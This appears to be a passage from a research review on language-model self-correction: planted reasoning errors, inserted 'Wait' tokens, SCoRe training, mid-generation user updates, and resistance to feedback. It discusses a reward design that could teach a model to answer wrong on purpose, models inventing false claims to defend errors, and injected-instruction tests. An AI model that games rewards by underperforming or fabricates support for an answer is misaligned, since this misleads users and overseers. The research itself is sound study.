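| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
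| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Silver and colleagues emphasise that every model sometimes recovered, including those with no special training for it. But the two small models in the table failed on almost nine in ten GSM8K problems, nearly all of which they could otherwise solve. Only R1, a large reasoning model, came close to full recovery. QwQ, also a reasoning model, did much worse when it continued another model's text. It seems to start checking itself only after an opening in its own style.

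Many of these errors contradict something in the question. In one example, the problem gives overtime pay as 1.2 times the normal rate and the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued with 1.5, then went back to the problem and corrected the figure. Nothing in the Darwin question would help a model catch 1869 this way. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted may be unrealistically easy to spot, and suggest planting wrong continuations to which the model itself gives high probability.

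### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A right final answer after a planted error doesn't prove that the model corrected anything, because it may have ignored the text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate the two. They took 7,691 problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, altered one step of each solution, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. A language model sorted the 21,238 continuations into three groups:

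| Benchmark | Unaided accuracy (%) | Ignored the error (%) | Corrected it openly (%) | Followed it to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy maths) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| All continuations | | 45.3 | 26.9 | 27.8 |

The figure of 27% for open corrections depends heavily on the instructions to the judge. When Jia and Mu tried four sets of instructions on the continuations that had not followed the error, the share that the judge counted as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people labelled 500 continuations by hand, and their labels agreed best with the instructions that gave 89.2%. By that count, open corrections would make up at most about 8% of all continuations. The distinction between following the error and not following it was much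 more stable, and the human labels matched the original labels on it in 96.2% of cases.

On easy problems, the written steps often don't determine Gemma's answer. It can solve a GSM8K problem whatever the altered step contains. On harder problems, Gemma depends more on what it has written. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a set of long arithmetic expressions. The human labels suggest that the original labels overstate how often Gemma followed errors on BIG-Bench Hard, but the rate there was still higher than on MMLU or GSM8K.

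Inserting a correction mid-generation may therefore change nothing if the model ignores its own steps, but a model that relies on them is less likely to notice the error unaided. The model also followed early errors more often than late ones, at 33.5% for errors planted a quarter of the way through its reasoning and 22.5% for those planted three quarters of the way through.

Jia and Mu's results on GSM8K are hard to reconcile with those of the other two studies. In their test, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer after 87.5% of planted errors, yet Tsui measured a blind spot of 97.1% for the same model on errors in GSM8K solutions. A smaller Gemma model solved about 96% of the problems in Jia and Mu's test, while Gemma 2 27B solved only 12.1% of Silver and colleagues' altered problems. Jia and Mu's restriction to problems that the model had solved before can't explain such a large difference,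 because the Gemma models solve about nine in ten anyway.

The type of error probably matters more. Jia and Mu changed one number or operator and left the earlier steps intact, so the model could still work from the original values. The errors Tsui inserted had already carried through to a wrong answer. Silver and colleagues' alterations could change the solution's interpretation of the problem. Each recovery rate therefore applies to one way of planting errors, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate for natural errors.

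### Making the model think for longer

"Wait" became popular through an experiment in which nobody planted any errors. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces and controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they call budget forcing:

1. To shorten the reasoning, the controller inserts the marker that closes the trace, and the model has to answer.
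2. To lengthen it, the controller blocks that marker when the model tries to write it, and adds "Wait" to the trace instead.

In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", skips one and concludes that there are two. When it tries to stop, the controller inserts "Wait", and the model spells out the word again and finds three. The controller responds only to the attempt to stop, so it doesn't need any information about whether the answer is right.

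Budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. When each word was used twice, the model scored 53.3% on AIME with "Wait", one problem more than the 50.0% it scored with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word. On MATH-500, two uses of "Wait" left the score at 93.0%.

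Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the relation between length and accuracy in *s1* comes from cutting the model's reasoning short. A model that must answer early does worse, so accuracy appears to rise as the limit is relaxed. Adding "Wait" to finished answers had much less effect. Over three runs on AIME 2024, a distilled version of R1 scored 77.8% with no "Wait", with one and with two, and it kept its answer 98.9% of the time after the first. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 28.3% to 30.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 15.6% to 18.9%. In the worst case, a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after one "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after another.

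These gains are much smaller than Tsui's 89.3%. The errors in Tsui's tests were mostly ones the model could correct but didn't, whereas the errors left at the end of an AIME solution are largely ones it can't find. Here "Wait" is also added after answers that are already right, and without a verifier nobody knows when to stop adding it.

Training can remove even the small benefit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studies models trained with reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit. Adding "Wait" made such a model write more, but didn't restore the usual gain from longer reasoning.

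An inserted word can also help for reasons unrelated to correction. *Well, Keep Thinking* (Jin, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) inserts "Well" once, when the token that ends the answer becomes one of the most likely next tokens. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on simple arithmetic problems from 15.6% to 50.6%, while "Wait" raised it to 21.1%. Much of the gain probably came from getting the model to answer at all, because it often stopped without writing anything, and these blank responses made up 58% of its wrong answers on GSM8K. When the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, "Well" lowered the GSM8K score from 48.9% to 34.3%.

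### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that training a model on examples of good corrections mostly fails to teach it to correct itself. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer maths problems twice, telling it between attempts that its first solution might contain an error. They then fine-tuned it with STaR, which uses only the model's own successful revisions, and with Pair-SFT, which pairs wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts.

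Both methods ran into trouble. One problem was collapse, in which the model learned to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes. The other was that the model's mistakes change as it learns. During training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. This is a reason for caution about Tsui's 76.0%, because he too trained on ready-made traces and tested on errors the model had not made.

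Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on errors that the model makes during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to produce self-correction, since a model can earn the full reward by getting its first answer right and never changing it. SCoRe uses two stages of training to avoid this.

In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second answer $y_2$ while its first answer $y_1$ stays close to what the original model would have written:

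$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(y_2) - \beta_2\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\big) \right]$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term penalizes the trained model $\pi_\theta$ more as its distribution of first answers moves away from that of the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model can't gain by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise.

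In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

$$b = \alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

with $\alpha$ ideally above 1. Two right answers earn 2 in total, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns $1 - \alpha$. For $\alpha > 1$, these rewards favour a mistake followed by a correction over being right twice, so a model could in theory learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model works against this, and the results show little sign of it. On MATH, first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

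| Method, on MATH | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The STaR row is for a version that also trained on right answers left unchanged. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

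Kumar and colleagues report that a model's second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than its first before SCoRe training, and 4.4 points more accurate after it. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The trained model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers. SCoRe therefore mainly addressed the problem that Huang and colleagues had found, that models can't tell when to leave an answer alone.

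The result for programming was stronger. Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 52.4% on the first answer to 64.6% on the second. The model corrected a wrong first answer on 15.2% of all problems, compared with 7.9% before training. On MATH, removing the first stage of the method reduced the gain between answers from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Revising some answers also worked better than the usual approach of only drawing more samples. A majority vote over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all 32 were independent and by 10.5 when half were revisions of the other half.

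SCoRe needs an answer key or test programs during training, but no outside information when the model is in use. It trains only one round of revision, after the model has finished an answer and been prompted to look for errors. Reasoning models, by contrast, correct themselves while they reason, without a prompt. Developers train many of these models with rewards for the final answer, and Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot.

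Developers can pass the habit on to smaller models by training them on a reasoning model's traces. In one of Tsui's tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 600,000 samples from R1 had a blind spot of -3.1% on GSM8K errors, compared with 68.9% for the Llama model it came from. In Jia and Mu's test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way followed planted errors on BIG-Bench Hard in 16.8% of continuations, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 20.2% of those questions unaided, and it was tested only on the ones it solved.

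## Do reminders and updates inserted into the reasoning change its course?

Users can also insert text while the model is answering. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked an agent to update a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. This is a reminder, an insertion that repeats an instruction the model already has. An update changes the facts or the task. If the user interrupts the Darwin answer with "Sorry, I meant *The Descent of Man*", the right answer changes from 50 to 62, because that book came out in February 1871. The model can often keep most of what it has written after a reminder, but an update may require it to abandon reasoning that was correct when it wrote it.

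### Reminders in the reasoning trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a simple way to put reminders into a trace. A controller compares the end of the trace with a list of trigger strings, $\mathcal{S}$. When one matches, it appends a prepared text, $v$, and the model continues from there:

$$\text{trace} = \begin{cases} [r_{<i},\, v] & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ ends with a string in } \mathcal{S} \\ r_{<i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

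Here $r_{<i}$ is the trace so far. The trigger can be the marker that opens the trace, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait" or "Hmm". The main experiments use the opening marker because it worked best. The model has not started reasoning at that point, so these experiments test the trace as a place for reminders but provide little evidence about correcting reasoning already under way.

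One test used IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing an itinerary without commas. For that example, the reminder inserted into the reasoning was "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." Such reminders raised the share of fully compliant answers by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was for R1-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. But repeating the requirement in the prompt achieved most of that gain, and moving the reminder into the reasoning added only 1.9 points.

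The position mattered more on SEP, a test in which the material for a task contains an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. The reminder told the model to follow instructions in the task block but not those in the data block. The table gives the percentage of unrelated instructions that each model ignored.

| Model | No reminder | Reminder in prompt | Reminder in trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
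| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

Using reminders in both the prompt and the trace worked best for every model and hardly changed quality on the main task. For at least one model, QwQ-32B, a single reminder worked better in the prompt than in the trace, by almost five points. This fits poorly with the proposed explanation that a reasoning model attends mostly to its own trace and little to the prompt. That explanation is based on attention maps, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

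The largest effect came from a reminder that contained almost no information. On XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, the R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Starting the reasoning trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised that refusal rate by about 40 percentage points, and the two larger models still answered nearly all the harmless requests. The same sentence had less effect when inserted in the middle of the trace or near its end.

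### Inserting a word to choose the next step

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, insert even less: a word or short phrase that starts a particular kind of reasoning step. "Next" tends to start a step forward, "Putting it together" a summary, and "Wait" a check. Their main aim is to shorten traces. The version they tested most works like this:

1. At each paragraph break, the controller measures the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. If it is low, the model continues undisturbed.
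2. If it is high, the model writes several candidate steps. One is its natural continuation, and the others start with inserted words for progress or a summary.
3. The controller scores the candidates, keeps the best one and discards the rest.

For a candidate step $s$, the score is

$$0.6 \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}(s)}\right) + 0.4 \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\big(R(s)\big)$$

Perplexity ($\mathrm{PPL}$) is low when the model gives its own words high probability. $R$ measures how much the model's predictions change between its early layers and its last one, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of deeper reasoning. $\mathrm{Norm}$ puts $\mathrm{PPL}$ and $R$ on a common scale. Perplexity alone can favour steps that merely repeat earlier ones.

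| Model | Accuracy without insertions (%) | Accuracy with insertions (%) | Trace length (% of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.1 | 72.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 | 74.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5 | 75.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1 | 77.6 | 47.4 |

These are averages over six benchmarks in mathematics and science. The lengths appear to cover only the finished trace, not the candidates that the controller discards.

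The choice of inserted words affects both accuracy and the length of the reasoning. When Yang and colleagues added a candidate phrase that prompts the model to check earlier work, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.9%. A phrase that prompts it to move straight to a conclusion shortened traces to 33% of their original length, but accuracy fell to 71.0%. Fixed sequences of inserted words did worse on hard problems than Yang and colleagues' flexible method.

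Yang and colleagues argue that excessive checking hinders reasoning. Part of their evidence is that Qwen3-8B wrote 12.5 times as many checking steps in its wrong answers on MATH-500 as in its right ones. Hard problems would produce both more checks and more errors, so this comparison doesn't show that checking does harm. The results with the extra checking candidate are better evidence, but they are mixed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, adding that candidate raised another model's score from 58.3% to 59.1%.

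### Updates that change the task

Wu and colleagues tested updates that change the problem itself, which reminders and single words do not. They took published maths and coding problems and had GPT-5 alter each one. The tested model received the altered problem first, and the update then restored the original. In one example, two sides of a triangle are 10 units long, the third is a prime number, and the task is to find the smallest perimeter, which is 22. The update changes the two sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third and asks for the largest perimeter, which is 31. People checked that every problem needed the update to be solved correctly. Wu and colleagues report that the full set has 1,401 problems.

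Because of this design, the updated problem is the published one, which the models may have seen in training. An update that changed a familiar problem into an unfamiliar one could be harder to follow.

In the simplest version, the controller cut the trace and inserted the update between tags. Accuracy fell by up to 60% for late updates, even though the system prompt included a notice that updates might arrive in this form. The most common failure was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model's reasoning treats the update as doubtful and continues on its original course. One trace from Qwen3-8B raised the possibility that the user had made a mistake, then kept the earlier result because the calculation seemed consistent. When the cut came 30% of the way through the trace, self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors. It was more common in maths than in coding, and rare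 in GPT-OSS-20B.

GPT-5 classified only the failed attempts. Without the rate of doubt among successful attempts, the 80% doesn't establish that doubt caused the failures, because some models might question an update and then accept it.

Changing the wording of the update gives stronger evidence. The guided version adds the first-person claim of verification described in the first section and ends with "Here's my updated reasoning process:". The controller wrote that claim and the model has verified nothing, but Wu and colleagues report that this wording removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500. That may be slightly too strong, because on their project page, Qwen3-8B reaches only about 95% of the GSM8K accuracy it had when it received the final problem from the start.

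On AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the guided wording reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. Qwen3-8B remained especially unreliable on code. The wording names the source, describes it as verified, commits the model to a revision and starts that revision. Wu and colleagues didn't test these parts separately, so the claim of verification may matter less than the instruction to revise.

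### Late updates and the cost of a restart

Late updates usually did more damage than early ones, even with the guided wording, perhaps partly because the reasoning often already contains an answer by then. When Yang and colleagues mapped attention in a single maths solution by Qwen3-8B, every step after the correct answer attended mainly to the step that contained it. If this is typical, a late update has to draw the model's attention away from an existing answer.

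Starting again would remove the old result but use more tokens. If a model has written a fraction $X$ of its trace when the update arrives, and the second attempt is as long as the full original, a restart takes $1 + X$ times the original number of tokens, or 190% at the 90% point. In most of the tests by Wu and colleagues, continuing with the guided wording took fewer tokens than a restart. The best case was GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems, where the total never exceeded 110% of the original and accuracy stayed about the same wherever the update came. Some of the coding updates supplied test cases, which may have made it easier to recover on that task.

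Very small models could not take advantage of this. Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its original accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, while the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters kept theirs. On AIME, a late change reduced the larger models' accuracy too, and the 32-billion-parameter model had the largest increase in reasoning length.

Some controllers for coding agents are designed to intervene before the agent has gone far with a wrong plan. *PAUSE* (2026) contrasts three kinds of trigger. SWE-PRM reviews the agent's recent steps at intervals. LivePlan asks for advice when a program detects signs of trouble, such as repetition or a skipped phase. PAUSE gives guidance once, at the agent's first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong. This fixed trigger avoids repeated reviews, but it can't respond to a mistake the agent makes later.

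### Telling a model to hurry

A user may also want the answer sooner. Wu and colleagues tested this by ending the reasoning trace early, which forces the model to answer, or by inserting a first-person sentence saying that the user wants a solution as soon as possible.

Closing the trace didn't reliably stop the reasoning. After an early cut on a hard problem, the final answer was sometimes ten times its usual length because the model kept reasoning there. When the controller also forced the answer to begin as code, models reasoned in the code comments instead. So an early cut can save less computation than the shortened trace suggests.

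When asked to hurry on easy problems, most models wrote less and stayed about as accurate. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, however, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ended their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B was calculating the probability that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that the player had won some prize. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. After the request to hurry, it divided 1/210 by 115/210 and wrote 1/105 instead of 1/115. The method and inputs were right, and an ordinary check would probably have caught the mistake.

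### The model's voice or the user's

Wu and colleagues also compared the guided version with an update sent as a user message. The user message did slightly worse, with the largest difference for Magistral-Small-1.2 on GSM8K and MATH-500. The researchers ignored formatting mistakes in this comparison because Qwen3 and Magistral often made them.

However, the user message contained only the update, while the guided version in the trace also had sentences endorsing the update and committing the model to a revision. The comparison therefore changes both where the update appears and what accompanies it. In a fairer comparison, between the bare user message and the bare tagged update in the trace, the user message did better. The guided version's advantage may come largely from its added sentences.

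The Thinking Intervention experiments also support this. On XSTest, a reminder in the second person ("you") worked about as well as one in the first person. In interwhen, the system that checks a fork of the reasoning, feedback on the Lean task worked better as a user message than in the model's voice. The feedback was compiler errors, which users often paste into a chat, so a user message may have been the more familiar form.

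Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?*, tested the position and style of inserted text on questions with several steps. Their method is separate from the one above, though it has the same name. One example question is who heads the government of Volvo's home country, and the invented new fact is that Volvo comes from Italy instead of Sweden. The controller can insert this fact when the trace mentions Volvo, either verbatim or rephrased to match the model's usual style.

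Across eight reasoning models, inserting the fact into the trace scored 6.8 to 20.2 points higher than stating it in the prompt. The advantage over a prompt with worked examples was much smaller. With the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the insertion scored 76.0% and the best set of examples 63.6%, but with QwQ-32B the examples scored higher, at 81.0% to 79.5%. A good prompt can therefore match an insertion when the developer knows the change in advance, but developers rarely know in advance about an update that arrives midway.

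Models seem to have trouble telling when someone has changed their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), researchers altered the first half of some reasoning traces, had the model continue, and asked it to report any suspected changes. Accuracy was usually close to chance. The models may have noticed more than they reported, since they follow instructions less reliably inside a trace. Still, the result helps explain how a controller can insert a false "I have verified" without the model objecting.

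### Newer tests with searches and websites

Tests from 2026 use newer models and different tasks, so they extend the interruption study rather than repeat it. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts search agents with new questions from the user. For example, an agent looking for the team that Louis Dunbar played for finds the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user then asks how many countries the team has played in. The agent has to keep the team's name but switch to the new question.

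Models trained with Search-R1 often searched for evidence on the new question and found it, but then answered the old question. Thakur and colleagues call this failure answer-target anchoring. It differs from self-doubt because the model accepts the update and acts on it until the last step.

Their remedy is to train on interrupted searches. New questions arrive after a random number of steps, and the controller deletes any answer that the model gives too early. An optional extra reward encourages reasoning that is closer to the new request than to the old one. For a passage of reasoning $h$, it is based on

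$$\Delta(h) = \mathrm{sim}(h, p) - \mathrm{sim}(h, n)$$

where $p$ is the user's requests including the new one, $n$ is the requests before it, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity in meaning. The benchmark splits questions from four multi-step datasets into parts and delivers the later parts as interruptions.

| Model and training | Whole question at once (%) | Question in parts (%) |
|---|---|---|
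| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 33.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch with extra reward | 33.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 41.5 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch with extra reward | 42.8 | 45.1 |

Training on interruptions clearly helped, and it didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. But the starting model also made a large difference. With Search-R1 training, the older Qwen2.5-3B lost about two thirds of its accuracy when the question came in parts, while the newer Qwen3-4B lost about five points. The extra reward helped the older model but added almost nothing for the newer one.

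When an agent acts on a website, an update can make the state of the site wrong as well as the agent's reasoning. In an example from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), an agent is comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user specifies a different starting point. A failing agent acknowledges the change but leaves the old location in the "From" field, then reports times for the wrong route. A successful one edits the field and has the site recalculate the route.

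Zou and colleagues inserted user messages 60% of the way through each of 165 web tasks. When the message corrected a mistake in the request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 54% of the tasks, compared with 2% when it never received the correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 41%. When the message added a requirement, Opus completed 55%, while none of the three open-weight models completed more than 30%. These agents do use updates. But the baseline runs never received the missing information, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the agents lost by not having the complete request from the start.

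The agents needed few extra steps to adapt when the message added a requirement, as the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model. Several updates in a row also worked for the Claude models. Opus completed 21% of tasks after one of three necessary updates, 36% after two and 42% after all three. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third update. Zou and colleagues present this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

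### How current products deliver a correction

Chat and coding products now let users send corrections to a running model. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button for adding context while ChatGPT works on a long query. According to developers' documentation, such a message generally reaches the model between steps.

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes what happens when a user sends a message while a GPT-6 model is working. The message joins a queue. The server finishes the current piece of output and any of its own tools that are already running, then starts a new response that includes the message. If the model is waiting for a tool result or an approval from the developer's application, the message stays queued until that arrives. Steering doesn't rewrite text that the application has already received, undo earlier actions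 or cancel tools that have started, so a correction that arrives after an agent has sent an email can only affect what the agent does next.

GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes a similar process for its Copilot agent. The software adds the correction as a new user message before the next call to the model. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the correction takes effect after that call. If the agent finishes first, the correction becomes the next request.

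Some products also let users delay a message. In Replit's *Message Queue*, users can set whether a follow-up message steers the agent immediately or waits until the current turn ends. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Enter sends a message into the running task and Tab queues it, according to a change note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex.

OpenAI and GitHub both deliver corrections as user input, so Wu and colleagues' results with guided wording are poor evidence of how well corrections work in these products. Wu and colleagues' test with user messages is closer, but the models had trouble with the format. Neither company's guide gives a success rate. GitHub advises developers to keep corrections short and warns that several in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. For a major change of direction, it suggests stopping the agent and starting again.

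## When do models keep a wrong answer despite good feedback?

A model can still be wrong after good feedback for different reasons. Suppose a verifier flags the year in the Darwin answer as wrong. If the model can produce the right year but repeats 1869, it hasn't revised its answer, which is entrenchment. If it replaces 1869 with 1861, it has revised its answer but failed to find the right one. A benchmark that scores only final answers counts both as the same failure, although they need different fixes.

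### Inventing support for a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that models defend errors with claims they can recognise as false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connects two cities. The right answer was always yes for the prime number questions and no for the others, so a model that answered wrongly had to invent specific details to justify its answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no.

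GPT-3.5 answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Both nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before doing any of the required work. That word stayed in the prefix, and the explanation followed from it. In separate sessions, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing. The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because the right reply to the decisive checking question was "no", and a model inclined to say "no" would do well.

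Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the questions about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on those about primes and 30% on those about flights. But when GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, about 95% of its explanations contained a claim it could recognise as false.

These numbers come from two models that are long out of date. Reasoning models work through a problem before responding, so they don't have to commit to an answer in their first word.

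### Snowballing in newer models

Reasoning models can get facts wrong that they seem to know. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. A much larger model located the faulty step in each wrong solution and, if the fault was factual, turned the fact into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a faulty step, the small model answered that question correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to interference from the surrounding reasoning. But some could be unlucky samples that the model would have avoided on a second try in the same context, and the test doesn't distinguish these from errors caused by interference.

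Experiments that set the earlier error rate give clearer evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total over many turns. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers.

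That immunity doesn't seem to extend to errors inside the trace itself. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into the open traces of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some passages solved a different problem. For instance, one question asked for the value of a polynomial at 8, and the passage evaluated a similar polynomial at 6. When the models only had to judge such a passage, most recognised that it addressed the wrong question. When the same passage was in their own trace, they often continued from it, and accuracy fell sharply. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short passages about an unrelated question.

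The models were bad, however, at recognising mistakes in passages that addressed the right question, and did worse at judging these passages than at solving the problem from scratch. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with these mistakes, but accuracy stayed far below what the models achieved without the passage. Being unable to spot the problem therefore explains only some of the failures to recover.

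Late evidence may make recovery harder. *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark of clinical reasoning, found that models tended to keep unsupported claims and reuse them in later turns. Delaying or withholding evidence made this worse. Explicit contradictions sometimes made the models more cautious but didn't reliably stop the claims from spreading.

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that snowballing gets worse as models grow. In long factual answers from Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter one. But the probability of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying these probabilities by the ratios shows that the probability after an unsupported claim also fell,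 from about 0.80 to 0.50. The larger model was therefore less likely to make an unsupported claim in either case, and the ratio rose because its unsupported claims were more clustered.

### Ten rounds of good feedback

None of these experiments gives the model much help. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction* (a different group from the one behind FLARE), tested what happens when the feedback is close to ideal:

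1. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is right, the process stops.
2. A feedback model sees the attempt, the right answer and, for some benchmarks, a full worked solution. It explains what went wrong without revealing the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it slips through.
3. The solver tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. This continues for up to ten rounds.

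The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. There were three kinds of feedback. With binary feedback, the solver learned only that its answer was wrong. With self-generated feedback, the solver saw the right answer and wrote the explanation itself. With strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation.

Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 with feedback from a strong model, 26.7 points higher than with binary feedback. On GPQA's science questions, it scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

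Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with a ceiling, the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback it received. The best models remained 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME, or roughly five to seven of the 30 problems, and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

The paper prints no formula for the ceiling. It refers to a classification of the remaining failures and notes that faulty feedback lowers the ceiling. A natural reading is

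$$\text{ceiling} = A + (1 - A)\,R$$

where $A$ is the accuracy after the last round and $R$ is the share of remaining failures that aren't the fault of the feedback or the question. If that is right, the size of the gap depends entirely on how the failures were classified.

### Resistance or inability?

OpenAI's o4-mini classified each of the two Claude solvers' failures as resistance (the solver did not follow good feedback), poor feedback, or another problem.

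| Benchmark | Claude 3.7: resistance (%) | Claude 3.7: poor feedback (%) | With thinking: resistance (%) | With thinking: poor feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
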